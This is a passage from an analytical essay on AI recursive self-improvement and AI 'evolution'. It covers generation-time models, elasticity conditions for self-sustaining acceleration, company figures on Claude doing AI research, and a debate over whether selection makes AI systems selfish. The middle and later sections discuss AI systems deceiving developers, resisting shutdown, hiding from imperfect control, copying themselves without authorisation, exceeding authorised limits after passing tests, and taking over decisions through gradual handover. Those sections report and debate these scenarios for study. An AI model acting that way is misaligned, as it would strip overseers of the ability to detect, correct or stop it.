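| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 | 149.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 155.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | 156.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 158.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 | 161.0 |

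Opus 4.8 can't have done much to build Fable 5 in the twelve days between their releases, so Anthropic must have developed them side by side. Release dates therefore make the cycle look faster than it is. The speed of the feedback loop depends on how long it takes to get from a model that staff can first use to a successor that it helped to build.

A new base model also takes longer to make than a new release. A company can train one base further in several ways and sell each result as a new version, but the base itself needs a much larger training run. Epoch estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations in total, though it labels this estimate speculative. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 100,000 chips would need about 145 days to do that many. A company also has to collect the data and choose a design before training starts.

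### Twelve months, then 0.8 times as long

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build, and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before because better models do more of the work. The first four generations take 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, the tenth takes 1.6 months, and the twentieth takes about five days. The total approaches 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so if nothing interfered, infinitely many generations would fit into five years. If each generation instead took 1.1 times as long as the one before, new ones would keep arriving, but the tenth would take 28 months and the total time would grow without limit.

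Something would stop the generations from getting shorter forever. If nobody can train a model in less than three months, for example, the speeding up ends after seven generations, and the company then produces four a year. Shorter generations also don't guarantee unlimited progress. If the gains in ability shrink by the same ratio, they die away like the disturbance in Turing's small atomic pile, and the lineage reaches its limit within 60 months.

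According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review now slows down work at Anthropic because people there can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Programmers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. If writing code is half the work on a project and becomes instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as it did. Anthropic now has Claude review each proposed change as well. In a test on old code, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, so human reviewers are still needed.

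### A model with more than one ratio

The single ratio does not show what determines whether it is 0.8 or 1.1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) break it down into quantities that companies could measure. The central one is *algorithmic efficiency*, which triples if a company needs only a third as much computing as before to train an equally good model. They ask whether progress would speed up if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same, and call such a speed-up a *self-sustaining acceleration*.

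The answer depends on *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Efficiency accelerates by itself if

*s* + *a* × *c* > 1

Here *s* is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements, with AI ability held fixed. *a* is the effect of AI ability on that rate, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on AI ability. At exactly 1, efficiency grows by a constant percentage each year. Below 1, the same effort adds a smaller percentage every year.

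With *s* at 0.4, *a* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.8, for instance, the sum is 0.8 and progress slows down. If AI systems became twice as useful to researchers, so that *a* rose to 1, the sum would be 1.2 and progress would speed up.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, *s* has been well below 1. As ideas get harder to find, an industry has to employ more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. Estimates of *s* for AI software are also too low for progress to accelerate without further help. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out this growing difficulty. Even if machines did all the research, progress could still slow because the remaining problems were too hard.

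The help from AI can also weaken, because research requires experiments that need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments. A thousand extra AI researchers with no extra chips would spend much of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments. Attempts to measure how far clever researchers can make up for missing chips have so far been inconclusive.

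Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large models. In the most extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, AI could invent any number of better algorithms, but the company would gain nothing until it had enough computing power to use them. There is good evidence that algorithmic progress so far has helped large models more than small ones. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found such algorithms because companies kept building larger models and wanted them. A company that couldn't get more chips would look for algorithms that didn't need them.

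AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them to a thousandth. Training as a whole would still need about half as much computing as before. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent with a robot that helps to pick apples, in response to researchers who say agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. The robot's early speed would be a poor guide to how much of the tree it can clear. For such reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

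Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data to build even better ones. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. This loop could relieve the shortage of computing power, but it is slower than the loop in which models help with AI research, because a data centre takes longer to build than a program.

The acceleration requires only the abilities that AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration, mostly in tasks that are easy to check, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. This specialised version of Good's loop could produce systems that surpass people in programming and much of mathematics while messier work improved at the ordinary speed. The gains might also spread to other tasks. For instance, a narrow system optimising for a benchmark could discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help with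 nearly everything.

### What AI companies report about their own research

The hardest quantity in the model to measure is how much more research gets done when AI improves. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and the figures below are Anthropic's. The figure for research tasks comes from a September 2026 post summarised in Raj's *AI is now building AI*, and the others come from *When AI builds itself*.

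| Measure | Earlier | Later | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Company records |
| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 = 1 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 | Company records |
| Output with Claude, compared with no AI | | 4 times, March 2026 | Median guess of 130 staff |
| Research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Claude |
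| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 | Claude |
| Claude's next research step better than the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Claude |
| Speedup of a small training program | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 | Timing the program |

The code figures measure quantity. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and expects the true gain in March to be somewhat below the fourfold guess too.

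The 26% is the share of Anthropic's internal AI research and development that Claude "leads". Anthropic rated this work on a scale from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for AI that works without any person. Claude leads at level 4, where it does most of a task from a general request and a person supervises. At level 3, it does large chunks under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude gave the rating.

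A model might overrate work done by models from its own family, and only an outside check could rule that out. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it implies a limited speedup. If those tasks took up 26% of the time and Claude did them instantly, the other 74% would remain, and the work as a whole would go only about a third faster. The rise from under 1% in six months is more striking than the level.

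The comparison of research decisions favours Claude because of how the cases were chosen. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. The researchers had chosen badly every time, so Claude's 64% doesn't mean that it usually has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this, but Cunningham and colleagues list the result among the best evidence for acceleration without this qualification. The result does show a clear improvement between models.

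The speed test is the most objective. Claude gets a program that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, so a 52-fold speedup is far beyond what people do in a working day. The task is also well suited to evolutionary search.

One of Anthropic's experiments, on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, came closer to a whole research project. Two researchers worked on the problem for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best possible result. A group of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents had 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as many as the two researchers. The result is impressive, but people had chosen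 the problem and written the rule for scoring the agents' work, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

The median OpenAI researcher used almost no paid AI computing in February 2026 but about $600 worth a day by late August, according to a chart from an OpenAI report reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Willison guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures suggest that researchers find the agents useful, although researchers don't pay for the computing themselves. The figures also measure the resources going into research rather than its results.

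If AI were already speeding up AI research a great deal, models should be improving faster. Growth in Epoch AI's index did speed up, from about 8 points a year to about 15, but Epoch dates the change to April 2024, around the rise of models trained to reason at length. Anthropic didn't release its coding agent until February 2025, so agents can't have caused it. Since then the pace has hardly changed. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April 2026, a rate of 16 points a year.

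I put more weight on this than on any number in the table above, because it measures the result. But it has two weaknesses. Models released in April 2026 reflect work done months earlier, when agents were worse. AI help might also have kept the pace steady when progress would otherwise have slowed.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

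### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless try to put numbers into their model. They rearrange the condition so that three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1.

Their first number is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. The second number, the one they don't know, is the rise in research effort for each extra point on Epoch's index. The third is how strongly the index responds to efficiency. They estimate this at 6.5, which means one more index point takes roughly 15% more efficiency.

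The loop is therefore self-sustaining if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Research on the early tools found no clear benefit to programmers, so Cunningham and colleagues assume no gain at the start and treat the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff as the total over the period. That works out to about 9% per point. The total gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

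Their conclusion rests on very uncertain inputs, with errors in both directions. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it applies to people's work, but research also needs chips. If staff account for a third of the cost of research and computing stays fixed, a fourfold gain in staff output multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, or about 3% per point.

However, an average over 16 points doesn't show how recent the gain is. If the whole fourfold improvement had come in the last eight points, the rate would be 17% per point, just over the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this growth and use a threefold increase per year.

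| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, 9% per point would already be enough. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold, as OpenAI's spending suggests, the return to research is lower and the threshold rises again. So I take the calculation as a reason to doubt that a runaway loop has begun, but not as a reason to think that one can't begin.

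Two of the authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, say much the same in a research note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They describe several ways in which an acceleration might fade, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

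### Forecasts that turn on the loop

Forecasts about the loop often seem to disagree more than they do, because forecasters are answering different questions. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028. In August 2025 METR asked two groups for the chance that the growth rate of *effective compute*, which is training computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

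Clark is forecasting what a system could do, whereas METR's panel was forecasting how fast progress would be. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown twelve- to fifteenfold a year. Tripling the pace would fit three years of that growth into one, multiplying effective compute by more than 1,700. A system able to build its successor alone could still fall far short of that pace if each successor had to wait for chips. The nine months between the two forecasts also matter, because most of Anthropic's reported gains came in that period. Clark's company has a commercial interest in people believing that its models will soon be able to build their successors, although it also has a good view of the evidence.

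Much of the disagreement is over research taste, the sense of which problems are worth working on and which results to believe. Anthropic concedes that people are still better at this and that it is unclear whether current methods can teach it. But it argues that great new ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never acquires good taste, each researcher can direct far more work than before.

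I think the argument is right about taste but leaves out computing. If setting the direction is 5% of the work and AI does the other 95% instantly, Amdahl's law allows a twentyfold speedup. But that 95% includes waiting for experiments to run, and smarter agents can shorten the wait only by needing fewer experiments. A forecaster who thinks good judgment can replace most experiments should expect a much faster loop than one who thinks AI research advances mainly by trying things.

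Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off. It is more concerned about futures in which the gains compound. But it lists shortages of chips and electricity among the things that might go wrong, and past trends in ability wouldn't reveal these shortages until they began to limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues add that the economy might not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger research budgets.

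Researchers in China are interested in AI systems that direct their own training, partly because they hope such systems could bring down the cost of each new generation. In a September 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, they propose a five-level scale for how much of the work a system does itself. Live Science describes the preprint in *Could AI ever build itself?*

Better measurements could narrow the range of forecasts fairly cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish the share of their research budget spent on running AI agents, which outsiders don't know. Companies could also give a newer model to randomly chosen research teams and compare their output with that of the other teams. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers and the same chips, and with twice the chips and the same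 researchers.

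## Who decides which AI systems are copied

A line of AI models varies, inherits traits and spreads at unequal rates, so it meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, even though a company that replaces one model with a better one seems to be doing ordinary product development, as a carmaker does. Some researchers therefore expect evolution to produce a new kind of being, shaped to preserve itself rather than serve its makers. Whether they are right depends mostly on who controls the copying.

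### The argument from competition

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that natural selection will shape AI systems whatever their developers intend. He reasoned that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and that competition determines which systems spread, because a company or an army that holds back its most effective system will lose to one that doesn't. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, he concluded, the systems that spread furthest will deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown.

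Selfish behaviour in this sense spreads a system's own information to the detriment of others, whether or not anyone intends it. Hendrycks compares an AI system that is easy to switch off with one so entangled in its owner's daily work that switching it off would be expensive. The second will last longer even if nobody designed it to. Similarly, an agent that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, and may earn more for an unscrupulous owner.

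Evolution also produces helpful animals, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes would work for AI. Under kin selection, a gene for helping relatives spreads if

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Natural selection favours helping a full sibling if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses, because full siblings have a relatedness of one half. AI systems and people aren't kin, so this reason for helping doesn't apply to them. Reciprocity, in which each side returns the other's favours, lasts only while people have something to offer, and Hendrycks expects a far more capable AI to gain little from us.

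Dan Hendrycks is right that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but this does little to show that they will come to seek power. Web browsers are one of his own examples of evolution outside biology, and Google's Chrome displaced Internet Explorer without seeking power.

The claim about competition has better support. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could read. Today's neural networks pick up abilities that their developers discover only afterwards, and developers accepted this loss of transparency because the networks performed better. Competition can therefore spread a trait that nobody wanted if it comes with one that people did want. Power-seeking could spread this way only if it came with good performance.

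Selection for selfishness also takes time. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a trait that gives it 10% more descendants per generation than the others. Half the population would have the trait after about 97 generations, which would take 24 years at four generations a year but four days at one an hour. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become that short eventually, which could happen only if people stopped approving each generation. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, sees some merit in his argument but points out that AI has few of the usual conditions for natural selection, such as large populations, a regular supply of new variants and life cycles that end in death.

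### Domesticated machines

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Those conditions are a minimum, and populations that meet them can still differ widely. Boudry and Friederich use a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, which classifies populations by how closely they resemble a textbook case of Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses, for instance, are a marginal case because they copy themselves at different rates but have no source of new variants. Lines of AI models differ from the textbook case in several ways.

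| | Textbook natural selection | Lines of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and mixing of genes | Mostly deliberate changes |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many models, including competitors' |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Anything up to a redesign from scratch |
| Choice of survivors | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

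Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the last row, which is why they compare AI models to domesticated animals.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Dog breeders have killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. The dogs varied, inherited their temperaments and left different numbers of puppies, so they met Lewontin's conditions for evolution, yet the result was the opposite of selfishness. Other breeders have produced fighting dogs. An army could similarly breed AI systems to kill, and those systems would be domesticated but dangerous.

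On this view, Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes natural selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. The criticism is fair. Calling domesticated animals selfish, on the grounds that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders with floppy ears, adds nothing to the fact that people like floppy ears.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could make AI systems selfish if people lost control of how the systems reproduce. The systems would then have "gone feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power. Boudry and Friederich add that a very intelligent system might plan its successors. That would make the process less Darwinian, but no safer for people if the system planned badly or had the wrong goals.

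### What buyers can see

Competition might still push developers to breed AI systems they don't want. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some risky technologies safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources per unit of energy, though early critics predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

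However, everyone can see a plane crash, and regulators know the main ways a reactor can fail. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than planes or reactors, and so more ways to go wrong, and that engineers understand it less well. They answer that farmers bred crops for centuries without knowing about genes, and that this selection wasn't blind. But they also mention that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties. Farmers who select plants for yield can't select against a poison nobody has noticed, and developers who select models by test scores can't select against a fault the tests miss.

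An AI system that understood how its developers test it might also hide its faults deliberately. Boudry and Friederich object that this explanation of selfishness is circular, because a system would need selfish aims before it had a reason to hide them. That objection is hasty, because in Harris's model deception increases whenever it attracts more computing, even if no aim lies behind it. Their stronger objection is that selfishness could build up by natural selection only if developers missed it or failed to correct it in one generation after another.

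### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but Müller and colleagues think the ecosystem scenario may be near.

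They also expect AI to evolve much faster than animals can. An AI system can pass on what it has learned, for example through an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a developer can attach to another copy of the same model. It can also borrow parts from public code. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that the paper compares this to bacteria, which can pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from another lineage instead of waiting for a mutation. Boudry and Friederich cite the same borrowing as a reason not to treat AI as a textbook example of evolution, because it mixes lines of descent. Both points can be right, since a process can be less like textbook natural selection and still spread a harmful trait faster.

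On this view, AI systems could become dangerous before they reach human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert resources that people need, whether or not it could outwit them. An earlier essay, *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, argues that computers can't evolve into humans' successors unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help. But evolution in general doesn't require such independence, since viruses evolve while depending on their hosts' cells for every copy. An AI system could similarly evolve while depending on people to run its computers.

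A rabies-like program would be a threat without surpassing human intelligence. Selection for spreading might make programs simpler, as it did in the artificial-life simulation Tierra, where the most successful programs were short.

Müller and colleagues also see a danger in breeding. Farmers have selected for milk, wool and larger grain, none of which helps an animal or plant escape the farmer. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what gives people control over other animals. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that engineers have made chess programs stronger for decades without making them harder to control. That is good evidence about specialised systems, but it doesn't extend easily to general models. A stronger general model may well contain more information about computer security and how people make decisions, whereas improving a chess program adds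 nothing about its operators.

Another warning is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. For example, a program might have a million stray copies, one of which is good at hiding. In each round, every copy replaces itself with ten new ones, and defenders then delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. After six rounds, about one ordinary copy is left, along with more than 15,000 copies of the hider. If no copy had been good at hiding, at the start or later, the same defence would have nearly eliminated the program. Imperfect control can therefore work if it starts while the copies are few and alike, so the Hungarian institute's statement that control must be "absolute and complete" is too strong.

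### Many owners, many breeders

Müller and colleagues also reply to Boudry and Friederich that some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can copy and modify them. A model that its developer selected for obedience may then pass to a platform that selects for keeping users engaged, or to criminals who select for skill at breaking into computers.

Boudry answers that these are still human breeders, only more of them. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, bred most of the crops and dogs we have. So many different preferences should also make it less likely that all AI systems evolve towards one selfish type.

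This is convincing about the average system but less reassuring about the worst one, because more breeders also means more chances that somebody will deliberately or carelessly release a program that copies itself. Boudry thinks this will probably happen eventually. He expects obedient AI systems to help hunt the feral ones, in a contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. That comparison would be weaker if a feral program could devise new attacks faster than the defenders could close the gaps.

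### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry then said in a letter to PNAS that the paper "overstated" how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They begin with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that because society might collapse, governments should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

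The principle supports measures that take little effort, such as keeping records of who copied what. It doesn't settle whether to ban open weights, because a ban would have major drawbacks and the principle is deliberately limited to "cost-effective" measures. Boudry already supports safeguards against self-replicating AI and thinks governments should probably ban such systems, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about urgency.

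Müller and colleagues argue in their reply that developers who breed AI systems can judge a complex model only by its behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out. For example, a model that fails badly in 3 of every 10,000 uses still has about a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. With a million uses a day, it would then fail about 300 times a day. Testing more cases helps only if they resemble the situations the model will meet. Müller and colleagues are right that breeding can fail in this way, but the failure doesn't require natural selection, since a badly tested medicine could have the same problem.

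Boudry thinks reports of deception by current models are mostly an effect of training on human writing, so someone who sets up a story about a rogue AI will get behaviour that fits it. He adds that AI companies retrain models that deceive, so deception reduces fitness. The reply is that deception gives a system leverage over people wherever it came from, which the system could use to gain further abilities, including replication. Retraining also acts only on the deception that developers detect, so a model that deceives more skilfully could survive it.

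AI systems have already copied themselves in tests without explicit instructions to do so, according to Müller and colleagues, who accept that this isn't a result of evolution but say it opens the way to it. Evolution in the wild, as in the ecosystem scenario, would also require the copies to vary, pass on their differences and keep themselves running. According to The Brighter Side of News's summary of the April paper, people still provide the maintenance AI systems need, and experiments in open-ended self-improvement remain in sandboxes (sealed-off test environments). A large model also needs expensive hardware, so a stray copy would have to run on machines whose owner didn't notice or didn't object.

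The last dispute is about the paper's warning of a "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI. Boudry points out that the coronavirus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues reply that their point was instead that scientists knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases reach people, and that stricter regulation could have limited those routes. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it gives no reason to think the moment is close. Müller and colleagues also allow that evolvable AI may be "just at the first steps".

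### From a warning to a test

Neither side explains how to tell when breeding has turned into an ecosystem. In a letter of 10 July, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators check an AI system and the software around it for five properties. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues treat as a step towards open-ended evolution, has most of these properties.

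| Property | Chat model that only answers questions | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Creates copies or new instances | No | Yes, within the experiment |
| Passes on changes | Only through its developer | Yes, through its archive of agents |
| Produces variants | Only through its developer | Yes, agents rewrite their own code |
| Faces selection | Yes, in the market | Yes, by scores on coding tests |
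| Can act on its environment | No | Only in a sandbox |

Boudry argues that the Darwin Gödel Machine is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce. Checking for the five properties would therefore reveal an evolutionary loop but not who controls it. Selection alone is also a poor guide, since almost every product is subject to it.

Rana and Singh propose controlling AI systems through rules for release. An agent should not be able to obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and its developer should be able to revoke any variant. Developers would also keep lineage records of prompts, memories, adapters and merged models, so that an investigator who found a fault in one system could trace related systems.

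Despite its title, the letter proposes no numerical threshold. Epidemiology suggests using the average number of further unauthorised copies that each unauthorised copy makes before somebody removes it. An outbreak dies out if this number is below one and grows until something stops it if the number is above one. Developers could estimate this number in a sandbox, though the result would depend on how well the sandbox imitated the defences of real computers.

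### When a developer holds a model back

Suppose a company is about to release a new model, but finds in internal tests that the model doesn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. The company shelves the release, as a breeder might decide not to breed from a dog that bites.

Boudry and Friederich could call this domestication, since the company rejected a variant that was hard to control. Müller and colleagues could reply that the fault appeared in a line of models the company was developing for greater ability. Both descriptions fit, but the company could act only because its tests revealed the fault. A model that kept within its limits during testing and exceeded them later would go on sale.

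Shelving a release doesn't necessarily end a model's lineage, because the company can still use its code, training data or answers to build the next one. In evolutionary terms, an unreleased model with many descendants is very fit. To breed out a fault, developers have to keep it from passing to the successor as well as from reaching the public.

Market pressure makes such decisions expensive. The median lead in Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks, so a company that delays a release by two months can lose its place. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $1 billion but carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $20 billion and everyone else $300 billion. Releasing the model is profitable for the developer, whose expected loss is $200 million, but the total expected loss is $3.2 billion, so the developer should hold it back. A law that made the developer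 pay for all the damage would change the decision, provided the developer could afford to pay.

Hendrycks's argument is most persuasive when applied to selection among companies. Even if every company breeds its models carefully, those that hold models back may lose customers to those that don't. Boudry and Friederich's reply depends on customers and regulators rewarding caution. Customers and regulators did reward it in airlines, but only because they could tell which airlines were careful.

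### Handover and combination

People could also lose their central place without AI systems replacing them through selection. Estep calls one such process instrumental succession. A common argument is that an advanced AI would protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources because these help with almost any goal. Estep observes that developers already do all this for their models by guarding the weights against theft, paying for upgrades, and buying chips and electricity. As a model improves, developers also let it make more of the decisions, so most of the control could eventually pass to it even if it never had goals of its own.

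Companies guard and improve refineries too, so only the transfer of decisions is distinctive. Whether people can reverse it depends on which skills they maintain. A firm that delegates its accounts to an AI can take them back while it still employs accountants, but ten years later it might have nobody able to do the work. This resembles the dependence Butler described, and the growing use of AI in AI research is an example. Careful control over copying would not prevent it, because people can hand decisions to a single model that is never copied.

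People and AI might also evolve together. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), by the biologists Rainey and Hochberg, suggests that growing dependence could join them into a unit that selection acts on as a whole. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced complex cells.

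Using AI constantly is not enough to create such a unit, because the combination of person and AI has to reproduce. An earlier paper of Rainey's, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a simple way this could happen, in which parents copy the contents of their own AI devices to their children's. If some combinations then led to more surviving children than others, selection could act on person and device together.

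This would be very slow, since a human generation lasts 25 years or more. The parents' model would be long out of date, so they would have to pass on things a newer model could use, such as stored memories. They would also have to pass on their own device's contents instead of buying the child whatever most people use, or the families would hardly differ. Such a unit would not necessarily be a single cognitive individual, and Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation would make it one.

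### Intelligence without independence

People and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, according to Boudry and Friederich. Cattle have been extremely successful in Darwinian terms, yet they have almost no control over their reproduction. A line of AI models could likewise spread around the world and become more intelligent with every generation while people still decided which models to copy.

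Breeders don't need to be as clever as what they breed if they can tell which of two variants is better. A weak chess player can compare two chess programs by seeing which one wins. Where breeders can't tell, as with much long-term planning, breeding no longer reliably produces better systems, whether or not the breeders keep control. An independent successor would also need other abilities, such as obtaining hardware and copying itself against its owners' wishes. Some of these overlap with skills that developers want, including programming and knowledge of computer security, so developers may have to give up some usefulness to keep a system under control.

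Control also takes time, and the shorter each generation is, the greater the proportional delay. If a new model takes 13 weeks to build and people take two more to test and approve it, each generation lasts about 15% longer. If AI systems could produce a successor in a day, the same two weeks of checking would make each generation 15 times as long. Competitors would have far more to gain by skipping the check than they do now.

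## How specialised systems surpass people, and what they add up to

Systems that do one job are the easiest for breeders to judge and control, and they provide the clearest cases of machines outperforming people. In these cases, the inputs and outputs usually have a fixed format. Examples are plentiful, either because people have collected them or because the program can generate its own, and a clear score separates good answers from bad ones.

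### Forty-four million games of chess

Chess meets these conditions about as well as any problem can. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind published in 2018, started with only the rules. Its neural network takes a position, coded as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, and returns a probability for each possible move. It also estimates how the game will end, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

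A search then improves on these first guesses. The program explores one line of play after another from the position, and at each step it follows the move with the highest value of

average estimate so far + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is how often the search has visited the position, *n* is how often it has tried the move, and *c* sets how readily the search explores. Suppose *c* is 1.5 and the search has visited a position 100 times. A move with an average of 0.2, a probability of 0.5 and 60 tries scores about 0.32. A move with an average of 0.1, a probability of 0.2 and 4 tries scores 0.7, so the search tries it next. When the search ends, the program generally plays the move it has tried most often.

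AlphaZero trained its network by playing against itself. After each batch of games, the training procedure moved the network's probabilities towards the choices the search had made, and its estimates towards the actual results. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better targets. This is a small self-improving loop, and because the rules of chess decide each result, the system can't score higher by only appearing to play well.

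The loop ran for nine hours, during which 5,000 specialised chips generated 44 million games. After about four hours, AlphaZero overtook the version of Stockfish then in use. In a 1,000-game match it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, though it examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. No person comes close to either program. The highest rating any human player has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, while the best chess programs are rated around 3,600 on separate lists. The human and program lists have no players in common, so their ratings are not directly comparable, but if they were, a 700-point lead would mean scoring about 98% of the available points.

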